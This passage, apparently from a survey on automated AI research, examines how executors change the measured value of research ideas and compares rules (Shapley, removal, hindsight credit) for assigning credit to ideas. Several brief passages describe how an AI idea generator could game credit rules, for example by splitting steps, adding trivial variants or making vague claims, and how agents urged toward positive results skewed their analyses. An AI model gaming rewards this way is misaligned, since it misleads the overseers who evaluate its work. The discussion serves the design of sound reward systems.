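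Bertran and colleagues then gave the job to AI agents. Four language models tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, under five sets of instructions that ranged from urging scepticism to encouraging a positive result. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the 4,946 analyses as invalid. Among the rest, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extremes. These figures exaggerate ordinary variation, because the most positive instructions openly encouraged the agent to search for a favourable analysis. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

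Copies of a single agent can disagree too. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 Claude Code agents that independently tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and disagreed about as much as human teams had. All of these analysts started from existing data, and executors who also had to collect the data could differ in many more ways.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured how much accuracy varies between implementations of the same machine-learning idea. They wrote descriptions of ways to improve a standard program that classifies rows in a table, then had AI agents write new code for each description many times. Among programs that a model rated as faithful to the description, accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In a typical case, twelve programs for the same idea scored between 86.25 and 87.5 percent,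 a difference of two answers on a 160-item test.

One percentage point can matter when ideas offer small gains. In each of two set-ups, one of which gave the coding agent more freedom, Ning and colleagues selected the best-scoring program and tested it on new data alongside fresh implementations of the same idea. The selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 points, and the fresh implementations by only 0.10 and 0.35. In both set-ups, more than half of the apparent gain therefore came from the particular program rather than the idea, so rewarding a generator with that program's score would have given it too much credit for the idea.

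However, a few tasks produced most of this difference, and on the median task it was only 0.02 to 0.03 points. Averaging five implementations also did not lead to clearly better choices of ideas than relying on one. On many tasks, every selection method did equally well, which left little room for repetition to help.

Repetition can mean writing the program again or training the same program again with different random numbers. If each idea gets $J$ programs and each program gets $K$ training runs, the variance of the idea's average score is

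$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{JK}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between programs and $\sigma_R^2$ is now the variance between training runs of one program. More training runs shrink only the second term. Writing and checking a program took about three times as long as a training run, and Ning and colleagues estimated that it would have to take roughly ten times as long before a second run was worth having. For ideas like these, then, spare computing time is better spent on a new implementation than on rerunning an old one.

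### A randomized trial of AI and human ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran the largest experiment with human executors to test whether a language model's research ideas are as good as they look on paper. In their earlier study, experts had rated AI ideas above those of human researchers, but nobody had carried the ideas out.

The trial recruited researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each chose preferred topics from a list of seven and then received a random idea from those topics without learning whether a person or a model had written it. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, which kept them feasible within three months. Of the 66 researchers who started, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. Each of the 43 spent 103 hours on average and produced working code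 and a short paper.

The executors could change experimental details, such as the dataset or the comparison methods, but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea in both groups. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project. The table compares their average scores, out of 10, with the scores reviewers gave the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

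| Measure | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and by 0.05 for human ideas, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). Human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but none of these differences was significant when each idea's reviews were averaged into one score. When Si and colleagues counted every review separately, the differences on four of the five main measures were significant. The per-idea analysis is more trustworthy, because reviews of the same project concern the same idea and executor and so are not independent.

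The trial is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

Random assignment makes the executors of the two groups equally skilled on average, so a consistent difference between the groups comes from the ideas, but it does not guarantee equal skill in a sample of 43. Executors given AI ideas rated their knowledge of the topic slightly higher (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9) but spent about 19 fewer hours on the work. Reviewers who checked the execution found no sign of a large imbalance. They scored faithfulness to the original idea at 6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones, and code quality at 3.58 out of 5 for both.

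Random assignment does not isolate the merit of any one idea, because each idea had only one executor. A brilliant idea executed badly could have received the same score as a poor idea executed well. Having several reviewers per project reduces the noise in judging the paper, but they all read the results of the same execution.

Scores before and after execution correlated weakly. The correlation for effectiveness was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas, and the correlation for excitement among AI ideas was −0.32. The reviewers had predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost perfectly, but their scores barely indicated which human ideas would do best.

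These correlations would be low even if the reviewers were good judges. If a single execution has a reliability of 0.25, a reviewer who knew the true quality of every idea would have scores that correlate at only 0.5 with the results. With about 20 ideas in each group, chance can also move a correlation by 0.2 or more in either direction. A moderate ability to pick good ideas could therefore have gone undetected.

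The size of the fall may also reflect how the AI ideas were chosen. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the original study sampled many AI ideas and selected among them automatically, whereas each human contributed one. If that selection favoured ideas that merely looked good on paper, it would have raised the scores before execution but not after.

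Some of the fall came from the execution. Six AI ideas included human evaluation, which the executors replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. A reviewer of one such project complained that the missing human evaluation made the results hard to interpret. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the main result. A larger reason was that reviewers of the finished work saw the results and noticed weak comparisons, high costs and other problems they had seldom considered when reading the proposals.

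The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the trial is weak evidence about the ideas of current models. In the more recent *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception in small language models. In 30 runs the agent started from an experienced researcher's idea, and in another 30 it chose its own direction. The two sets performed about equally well.

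The same AI agent executed the ideas in both conditions, so execution skill did not differ. But the agent could revise the human idea or abandon it after a fair try, and it then tested many more methods. The final result therefore depended less on the starting idea than in the 2025 trial, where the executors had to keep the proposed method. The best AI methods also beat the best human ideas on all seven problems that had human proposals. That comparison favours the AI, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

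### Swapping the executor

The clearest evidence that an idea's measured success depends on its executor comes from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet and then GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. Claude had generated the ideas, 50 for each of two tasks. The post-training task was to improve how a small model learns to solve mathematics problems, and the pre-training task was to train a small language model from scratch more efficiently. The table gives the share of ideas that ran and produced a valid result.

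| Task | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as executor | GPT-5 as executor |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 84% | 42% |
| Pre-training | 90% | 78% |

On the post-training task, a net 21 of 50 ideas went from success to failure because a different model wrote the code. The gap on the pre-training task is only six ideas, and part of it may be due to chance.

The figures show that the executor determined which ideas were tested, but they don't measure how well those ideas worked. This distinction matters little in training a generator, however, because Si's team gave every failed run a reward of zero. Suppose every post-training idea would reach an accuracy of 0.60 if implemented correctly, compared with 0.48 for the existing method. At the completion rates in the table, the same ideas would earn an average reward of 0.50 with Claude as the executor, slightly above the existing method, and 0.25 with GPT-5,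 far below it.

Si's team describe the effect of a weak executor as noise in the reward, but it probably also biases the reward against complicated ideas. These are harder to implement, so they will fail more often than simple ideas of equal merit. A generator that Si's team trained on these rewards did drift towards simple ideas.

The swap does not show why GPT-5 completed fewer runs. GPT-5 may have been a weaker programmer on these tasks regardless of the idea, which would be an executor effect. Or Claude's ideas may have been written in a way that is easy for Claude to follow, which would be an interaction. Claude completed more of its own ideas than GPT-5 did of its own, which fits the first explanation but could also mean that GPT-5 proposed harder ideas. Claude was not tested on GPT-5's ideas. If it completed more of them than GPT-5 did, GPT-5 would be the weaker executor in general.

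One way to compare generators fairly is to give all their ideas to the same executor. *rTaste* (2026) does this with a separate engineer model and audits every departure from the plan. This removes the executor effect from the comparison but not the interaction between idea and executor, so a generator could still score higher by proposing ideas that suit that particular engineer.

### Separating idea and execution in finished papers

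Testing the same idea with different executors takes a lot of resources, so it would be easier to judge the idea and its execution separately by reading the finished work. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, tried this with 953 economics papers. Language models wrote 912 of them for the University of Zurich's APE project, which automates public policy research. The other 41 were human papers from two leading journals. The human papers won 83 percent of direct comparisons by an AI judge.

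Li scored ideas and execution separately. To score the idea, a model condensed each paper's abstract and introduction into a paragraph with the question, approach and claimed contribution, but no results. Two other models estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional. To score the execution, an AI judge read the full paper and rated six qualities, including the data, statistical methods and writing.

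| | Human papers | AI papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea (probability of being exceptional) | 47.1% | 16.5% | 2.23 |
| Execution (out of 5) | 4.38 | 3.84 | 0.90 |

Li attributes 71 percent of the difference in quality to ideas and 29 percent to execution, dividing each gap (2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution) by their sum. Li calls this a variance decomposition, but variances depend on squared differences, and squaring the two gaps would attribute 86 percent to ideas.

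Both calculations assume that a gap of one standard deviation in ideas matters as much as the same gap in execution. Li's data suggest otherwise, since the execution score had a correlation of 0.40 with a paper's rank in the APE project's tournament, and the idea score had a correlation of only 0.22. Weighting the gaps by these correlations would reduce the share for ideas to about 57 percent, so the split depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of weights. The 57 percent figure is no more authoritative than 71 percent, partly because the same AI model rated the execution and judged the tournament, which could have inflated the correlation for execution.

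A more basic weakness is that the idea score measures how much an idea resembles those that prestigious journals accept. The two models learned to score ideas from the prestige of the journals that had published them, mostly in research on management and organizations instead of economics. Such journals had already accepted all 41 human papers, while the AI papers had passed no comparable selection, so some of the gap in idea scores comes from that difference.

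Forty-one papers are enough to show that both gaps exist, though sampling error alone would move the 71 percent by about 8 points either way. The more serious limitation is that the papers come from only two journals, so at best they represent successful human economics research rather than all of it.

Li's scores also do not fully separate the idea from its execution. The choice of method appears in the paragraph that Li used to score the idea, and it is also part of the most heavily weighted quality in the execution score, so an unsuitable method could lower both. About 74 percent of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, but only 24 percent of the human papers did. This method compares how outcomes change in a group affected by a policy and in a group that is not.

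An introduction written after the work is finished may not describe the original idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traces how researchers revise their ideas in response to results, so that the published idea is rarely the one they started with. A good executor can thus improve the idea as well as the test. It is also hard to tell from the text alone which revisions are improvements. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge who read only the final text preferred an untested rewrite of the idea to the version the researchers had carried out.

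Li's finding that AI ideas are weaker than human ones also conflicts with the 2025 trial, in which experts rated the AI ideas higher before execution. Both results could be right, since the fields, models and human samples all differed. But two ways of scoring unexecuted ideas gave opposite rankings, and Li's study didn't compare the ideas after execution, so it can't show which scoring method is more accurate.

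### Ideas too vague to have a single value

These comparisons all assume that different executors can carry out the same idea, but some ideas are too vague for that. In the 2025 trial, one researcher found the assigned idea so unclear that they would have had to invent the details of the method. Si, Hashimoto and Yang dropped the project because the result would have measured the researcher's idea instead of the assigned one.

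*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether a description is ready to implement. A description fails if two competent people could make materially different choices about the core method, with no evidence of which choice the author intended. Routine settings and choices the author deliberately left open don't count. One description failed because it didn't clearly define "activated parameters", so a reader could not tell how large to make the comparison network.

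One dataset contains 163 real gaps, taken from reproducibility reports and from programmers' questions about published code, and 497 more created by altering one essential detail in complete descriptions. The best of 13 language models found and correctly classified 9.6 percent of the real gaps, averaged across categories. The same model found 40.5 percent when it only had to describe the gap, so much of the difficulty was in the classification.

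An executor that doesn't notice a gap in a description will usually fill it with a guess, and the code may still run. In a test with 20 incomplete descriptions, a model's code ran 70 percent of the time but implemented the intended detail only 30 percent of the time. With the missing information supplied, these rates rose to 95 and 90 percent. A completion rate like the one in the executor swap can therefore include runs that tested a different idea.

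Ma, Zhao and their team also examined the 24 AI proposals from the 2025 trial and confirmed gaps of this kind in seven. The executors had filled those gaps themselves, so the scores for those seven partly reflect the executors' ideas. The check did not cover the human proposals, so it can't show whether vagueness explains why the AI ideas' scores fell more.

Suppose an idea can be read in two ways, one leading to a method worth 8 points and the other to a method worth 2. If executors choose between the readings at random, the average result is 5. If a more experienced group picks the better reading 90 percent of the time, the average is 7.4. More executions would estimate either average more precisely, but neither average is the value of a single method. Here the variance model counts part of the executors' inventiveness as merit of the idea.

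Before testing an idea that leaves out a necessary choice, a laboratory could ask the idea's generator to make it. If the generator can't, the executor who makes the choice has a claim to some of the credit.

### Merit with a given executor

Whether an idea has merit apart from its execution depends on the kind of merit. The hypothesis that a protein drives a disease is true or false regardless of which laboratory runs the trial, and poor execution only weakens the evidence. But many research ideas propose a method, such as a new way to train a model, and judging how well a method works requires assumptions about the people or programs that will carry it out.

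The variance model makes the same assumption less visibly. The idea effect is an average over executors, so it changes if the group of executors changes. Consider two ideas and two kinds of laboratory:

| | Strong laboratory | Weak laboratory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Idea B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Idea B has the higher average if the two kinds of laboratory are equally common, but a strong laboratory should choose A. If three quarters of laboratories were strong, A would have the higher average, at 7 compared with 5.75, even though neither idea had changed.

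Ning and colleagues define an idea's quality as the expected result of a new implementation by a specified executor with specified instructions and a specified budget. This is the right reward for a generator that always works with one laboratory, since the generator should also learn which ideas suit that laboratory. If a generator's ideas will go to many laboratories, its reward should be an average over executors like those who will use them. If the interaction between idea and executor is small, all executors rank ideas in much the same order, and speaking of an idea's own merit does little harm.

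Measuring the size of the interaction takes many executors. Even simpler estimates can be unstable in small groups. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that its analysis of why human teams differ was unstable with 20 teams, so it used all 73.

Engineers should therefore store with every result which executor produced it, along with the executor's instructions and budget. Executors improve, and AI executors improve quickly, so an idea that failed in January 2026 because GPT-5 could not write the code may deserve another test with a newer model.

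## Dividing credit among the ideas behind a later discovery

An idea that fails its test, or is never tested, can still contribute to a discovery years later. Partial credit rewards that contribution. If only the hypothesis that finally passes its test earns a reward, a generator learns to ignore ideas that are useful mainly because they lead to other ideas.

Suppose a generator can propose either an ordinary drug hypothesis, with a 4 percent chance of validation, or a better way to measure how strongly drugs block their targets. The new measurement would raise the success rate of the next 50 drug hypotheses from 4 to 8 percent. That would add two validated results on average, as many as 50 ordinary hypotheses would produce. But if the generator receives a reward of 1 for each hypothesis validated in a trial, it gets 0.04 on average for the ordinary hypothesis and nothing for the measurement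 method, because no trial can validate one.

An agent that proposed the measurement and all 50 hypotheses in one long attempt would not have this problem, because the return from an action includes every later reward. But engineers usually score each proposal separately, and most of the 50 hypotheses would come from people or other systems.

### False hypotheses and negative results

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses while working within Copernicus's Sun-centred system, whose circular orbits were wrong. Prout's claim that atomic weights are whole numbers was also false, though the discovery of isotopes eventually explained why it was nearly true. A reward of 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one gives neither idea any credit. Most false hypotheses lead to no later discovery, however, so any credit has to depend on what followed from them.

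A negative result can help by showing researchers which tests to skip. Suppose laboratories plan 20 more tests in a line of research where nothing can succeed, and an early experiment shows this convincingly. If they instead test 20 ordinary hypotheses, each with a 4 percent chance of being validated, they gain 0.8 validated results on average. Most of the credit belongs to the experiment. A generator rewarded for every refuted hypothesis could earn credit by proposing claims that nobody would have pursued, even though refuting them saves no tests.

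Scientists can take years to see how much a negative result rules out. According to Dwarkesh Patel, physicists in the 1880s thought Michelson's failure to detect the ether ruled out only one theory of it. Einstein abandoned the ether altogether in 1905.

### Dormant papers

Some papers attract almost no attention for decades and then become heavily cited. Researchers call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a measure of this delay. On a graph of a paper's yearly citations, they draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations, and add up how far the paper falls below the line each year. If $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ and $t_m$ is the peak year, the "beauty coefficient" is

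$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max\{1,c_t\}},\qquad \ell_t=c_0+\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t$$

A paper whose citations grow steadily to their peak stays on the line and scores 0. A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20, scores 90. If the 20 citations come in its twentieth year instead, it scores 190. A paper "awakens" in the year when its citations are farthest from the line.

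Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22 million papers. Most scored low, and no gap in the scores separated ordinary papers from sleeping beauties. Chance does not explain the high scores. When the researchers shuffled citations among physics papers while preserving their time order, no paper scored above about 30, but in the real data one scored 1,722. The table shows four of the 15 highest-scoring papers across all fields.

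| Paper | Published | Awakened | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

Citations to the graphite oxide paper rose sharply three years after physicists isolated graphene, probably because graphite oxide is a convenient starting material for making it. Such delayed citations often come from other fields. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80 percent received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. A reward that counted only the first ten years of use within one field would miss most of these papers' contributions.

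Citations are an imperfect measure of use, though. Pearson's paper contains an early form of principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data. Harold Hotelling developed the method independently in the 1930s, and statisticians used it for decades while Pearson's paper had few citations. It is unclear how much of that use resulted from Pearson's paper.

Keeping every old idea under review would also bring diminishing returns. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports from earlier work that the longer a paper has gone almost uncited, the less likely it is to awaken, and that this chance falls rapidly. A system could reasonably stop checking most old ideas if it kept the records needed to reward any that awakened.

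### Four rules for dividing credit

Pignatelli and colleagues point out that researchers have no settled mathematical definition of credit. Simple rules for dividing it can give very different answers. Suppose a team is developing a new treatment and three ideas are already available. Idea A is that a certain protein drives the disease. Ideas B and C are two ways of blocking the protein, and either would be enough. The team uses A and then B.

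Last-step credit gives the whole reward to the last idea that led to the discovery, here B. If the team had known how to block the protein before anyone linked it to the disease, A would have come last and received the whole reward.

An idea's removal credit is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without it. Without A there would be no treatment, so A gets 1. Without B the team could have used C, and without C it could have used B, so B and C each get 0.

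The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each idea's credit over every order in which the ideas could have arrived. In each order, the idea that first makes the discovery possible gets a credit of 1.

| Order of arrival | Idea that makes the discovery possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. For $n$ ideas, the share of idea $i$ is

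$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i)\big]$$

where $P_i$ is the set of ideas that arrive before $i$ in a given order, and $v(S)$ is 1 if the ideas in $S$ are enough for the discovery and 0 otherwise.

The fourth rule splits the reward equally among the ideas on the path the team took, so A and B each get half and C gets nothing.

| Rule | A | B | C | What it rewards |
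|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0 | 1 | 0 | Finishing |
| Removal | 1 | 0 | 0 | Being irreplaceable |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Average contribution across all orders |
| Equal shares on the path | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Being used |

The Shapley value suits dividing a fixed prize. Zhang lists three of its properties: the shares add up to the whole reward, ideas that contribute equally get equal shares, and an idea that contributes nothing gets nothing. It is the only rule that has these three properties and a fourth, that an idea's credits from separate discoveries add up. Removal credit need not add up to the reward. With a reward of 1, if A and B were the only ideas and both were essential, each would get 1. If B and C were each sufficient without A, both would get 0.

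For training a generator, however, removal credit is often better, even though it seems unfair to B. Suppose A is established, and B and C each have an independent 50 percent chance of working. Proposing B raises the chance of a treatment from 50 to 75 percent, so the proposal is worth 0.25. Removal credit gives B a credit of 1 only when B works and C doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time, so B's average credit is also 0.25. Under the Shapley value, B would average only 0.17.

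A generator could exploit some of these rules. Under equal shares, it could raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting B into two smaller steps. Under the Shapley value, a generator that had proposed both A and B could raise its total from 5/6 to 11/12, at C's expense, by adding a trivial variant of B, because another substitute for B increases A's share. Last-step credit encourages a generator to wait until others have nearly finished.

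The Shapley value also requires knowing what every combination of ideas would have achieved, and 20 ideas have about a million combinations. Zhang describes a method, SCAR, that estimates Shapley values for the parts of a language model's reasoning by sampling some of the combinations. Another method, SPRO, uses a form of removal credit that measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls without a given step. Training with SPRO was reportedly 3.4 times as efficient as training that gave every step the same credit.

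Medical research can't be rerun with one idea removed, the way a computer can rescore a mathematical solution with a step missing. A language model could instead predict what would have happened without the idea, as in a method called C3, which replaces one turn of an agent's work with a default action. Zhang cautions that the result depends on both the prediction and the choice of default.

### Credit in hindsight

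Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed a way to estimate credit from outcomes without rerunning anything. They compare how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it looks once the outcome is known. For an action $a$ in state $x$ and a later outcome $y$,

$$\frac{h(a\mid x,y)}{\pi(a\mid x)}=\frac{P(y\mid x,a)}{P(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the agent takes the action, and $h(a\mid x,y)$ is the probability that it took the action, given that outcome $y$ followed. By Bayes's theorem, the ratio $h(a\mid x,y)/\pi(a\mid x)$ equals the probability of the outcome after that action divided by its overall probability. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

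The generator in the importance-sampling example proposed 80 percent enzymes and 20 percent receptors, with success rates of 5 and 10 percent. Out of 1,000 proposals, 40 enzymes and 20 receptors succeed. Receptors make up a fifth of the proposals but a third of the successes, so their ratio is 1.67. The ratio for enzymes is 0.83.

One version of the method multiplies the reward by $1-\pi/h$. This gives a successful receptor a credit of 0.4 and a successful enzyme −0.2. Failures get zero, so the average credit is 0.04 for a receptor and −0.01 for an enzyme. Each average equals that group's success rate minus the overall rate of 6 percent.

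The calculation ignores time, so the method avoids giving extra credit to whatever happened shortly before the reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a small task in which only the first choice affects the final state and the states in between look identical. Temporal-difference learning failed, and random rewards along the way made Monte Carlo learning worse. Hindsight credit based on the final state coped best with these random rewards. Hindsight credit based on the total return did no better than Monte Carlo learning, because the total included them. A research system would therefore do better to calculate hindsight credit from a specific result, such as a successful trial, than from a total score for everything that followed.

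An action that the agent always takes also has a ratio of 1. If a generator proposed A in every attempt, A would earn no credit even if no discovery were possible without it. This does no harm in training, because the generator already proposes A every time, but it makes the ratio unsuitable for dividing a prize.

### Hindsight credit for language-model agents

The original method trains a separate model to estimate $h$, which is difficult when an action can be any piece of text. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own language model instead. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and calculates the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. Actions with above-average probabilities receive credit in addition to the usual credit for the whole attempt.

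Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO with a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. They compared it with the standard GRPO method, which gives every step in an attempt the same credit. HCAPO raised the success rate from 77.6 to 91.4 percent on ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 73.8 percent on WebShop. It also cut the number of steps the agent took in WebShop from about 7.8 to 5.8, and the extra calculation took up only 8.3 percent of training time.

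HCAPO's improvement over GRPO is less certain on WebShop than on ALFWorld. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, report that GRPO with a model of the same size had a success rate of 75.4 percent on WebShop, which is higher than HCAPO's. Their figure for GRPO on ALFWorld was 73.4 percent, which still leaves HCAPO ahead. Even so, in Tan and colleagues' own comparison, HCAPO's lead over an earlier method that compares actions taken in similar situations was less than one percentage point.

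HCAPO also uses an approximation that could work badly for research. It divides an action's hindsight probability by the average for all steps in the same attempt, instead of by the action's probability beforehand. Suppose a routine step has a probability of 0.95 both before and after the outcome is known, while a surprising but decisive step goes from 0.1 to 0.5. The correct ratios are 1 and 5. HCAPO would divide 0.95 and 0.5 by their average of 0.725 and get 1.31 and 0.69, so the routine step would receive more credit. A safeguard removes negative corrections from successful attempts, so the decisive step would keep its ordinary credit but gain no extra. The method also relies on the language model recognizing which actions lead to success. It can do this for a task like heating an egg in a kitchen, but it lacks the necessary knowledge for an open scientific problem.

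Zhu and colleagues calculate the ratio differently, as the chance of success after a step divided by the chance before it. They estimate both by combining many attempts that passed through the same states. Their agent succeeded in 96.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks. The formula assumes that each action has only one possible result, though, and an experiment can have several. When the protein hypothesis passes its assay, its chance of validation rises from 0.04 to 0.10, a ratio of 2.5. Part of that increase comes from luck in the assay, but the formula would credit all of it to the decision to run the assay.

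*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) returns to decisions that seemed to reduce the chance of a correct answer and tries alternatives. With a smaller model, its agent answered 44.9 percent of search-based questions correctly, compared with 44.3 percent for HCAPO. Laboratories can rarely go back like this. Zhang notes that hindsight alone cannot separate luck from contribution. Receptors could therefore have a high ratio only because the laboratory happened to be well equipped for them.

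### Simultaneous discovery and time saved

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently. Darwin drafted the theory in the 1840s but had not published it by 1858, when Wallace sent him an essay with the same idea. Colleagues presented both men's work together that year, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Patel notes that both men credited Charles Lyell, whose *Principles of Geology*, first published in 1830, argued for the vast stretches of time that natural selection requires.

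If Lyell's contribution was essential and either Darwin or Wallace was enough to complete the theory, their case is the same as that of A, B and C. Removal credit gives Lyell 1 and Darwin and Wallace 0, because each of those two would have made the discovery without the other. The Shapley value gives Lyell 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. Both calculations treat a discovery as something that either happens or doesn't, although removing one scientist would more likely delay it.

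If somebody else would soon have had the same idea, its contribution is the time it saved. Let $T$ be the date of the discovery, $T_{-i}$ the date it would have happened without idea $i$, and $b$ the benefit of having the discovery for a year. The credit for acceleration is then

$$b\,(T_{-i}-T)$$

Without Darwin, the principle of natural selection would still have appeared in print around 1858, so he accelerated it very little. He deserves more credit for the mass of evidence in his book, which Wallace might have needed many years to assemble. Wallace's essay prompted Darwin to set aside a much longer book and write the *Origin*. Without Wallace, Darwin would probably have published later, so Wallace earns some credit for hurrying him, which a rule based only on the content of Wallace's idea would miss. Acceleration can also be negative, when researchers test a persuasive but wrong idea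 instead of a better one.

Estimating when the discovery would otherwise have happened is difficult. Suppose five other groups are working on the problem and each has a 10 percent chance per year of having the idea. The expected wait is about 2.4 years. If each group's chance is 2 percent, the wait is about 10.4 years, and the credit is more than four times as large. Nobody can measure these chances precisely. They are also not independent, because the groups read the same papers, and a work like Lyell's can raise all their chances at once.

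Engineers, unlike historians, can give other generators the same information and count how often they propose the same idea. An idea that most of them propose probably saves little time. But models trained on similar data may share more ideas with one another than with human researchers, so the count could make an idea look more replaceable than it is. A more direct test would be to withhold a random sample of ideas and record how long other people take to publish them. This would give real values of $T_{-i}$, but it would delay the ideas in the sample, so it would be hard to justify for a promising medical treatment.

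### How far back credit should go

Partial credit has no natural stopping point, because Lyell also built on earlier geologists, who had predecessors of their own. If a discovery had 100 essential ancestors, removal credit would give each 1, and the Shapley value would give each 0.01, which could be too little to affect training. Crediting ideas for acceleration does not set a limit either, since an idea that arrived two years early may have brought forward everything that followed from it.

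Passing back a fixed fraction of the credit at each step can limit the total. If each idea keeps half of what it receives and passes on the rest, an idea ten steps back keeps about 0.0005 of the reward. But this brings back the bias towards recent ideas that hindsight credit avoids. For training, it is better to calculate credit only for decisions by systems that engineers can still adjust, because a reward cannot affect the decisions of past scientists such as Lyell. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), a system that trains on research histories, also gives an idea no credit just for being an ancestor of a discovery.

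Partial credit can also reward early claims that are too vague to have helped. Patel remarks that the essence of natural selection must have been obvious to herders for thousands of years, but they did not discover evolution. A generator could exploit partial credit by writing that each of 1,000 proteins "may play a role" in a disease, since one of those claims would probably precede a real discovery. Hindsight credit offers some protection, because a claim that the generator makes every time has a ratio of 1 and gets no credit. Engineers could also require each claim to be specific and dated, and give credit only if there is evidence that it changed what later researchers did.

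That evidence is often missing. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity cites no other papers, and historians still disagree about how much Michelson's experiments influenced it. Which ideas seem important can also depend on the records used. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated beauty coefficients from citations in patents and in scientific papers. The correlation between the two was only 0.09, so papers that scientists had long overlooked were hardly more likely than others to have been long overlooked by inventors.

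AI systems cannot yet fill these gaps reliably. *Ideas Have Genomes* (2026) tested them on 1,029 questions about which scientific ideas descend from which, and the best system answered 27.3 percent exactly right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends preserving prompts, retrieved information, intermediate hypotheses, criticisms and human interventions, so that researchers can check whether a discovery would probably have happened without the AI's contribution. Even a complete log would leave out what the model learned before the project began. A language model that proposes B may have learned A from a paper in its training data that the log would not mention.

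## Systems that record contributions and pay credit later

A log of who contributed what can guide training or payment. *DiscoveryRSI* uses such a log to decide which of its agents' actions a language model should learn to repeat. Tomašev and colleagues propose using one to pay the owners of ideas, possibly decades after the ideas appeared.

### How DiscoveryRSI assigns credit

DiscoveryRSI is a team of language-model agents that develops hypotheses, mainly from medical and biological data. A Lead agent chooses directions and assigns work, Generation agents propose hypotheses, and Evolution agents revise them. Each hypothesis includes a claim, a plan for testing it, criteria for interpreting the results, and alternative explanations.

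The system stores every revision as a new version with a link to its parent. A version that combines two hypotheses has two parents. The system also keeps the drafts, data and scripts behind each version, and records which agent produced them.

Critic agents then compare hypotheses in pairs, blind to their origin. They prefer one, call a tie, or abstain for lack of evidence. TrueSkill, a statistical method for rating players from the results of their games, turns these verdicts into a score for each hypothesis and a measure of its uncertainty, $\sigma$. DiscoveryRSI ranks hypotheses by the score minus $2\sigma$, so a few lucky wins are not enough for a high rank. The weight of a hypothesis is

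$$q = \min\left\{2,\;\; 0.5 + 1.5\,r\cdot\frac{n}{n+2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma/8.33} + 0.25\,p\right\}$$

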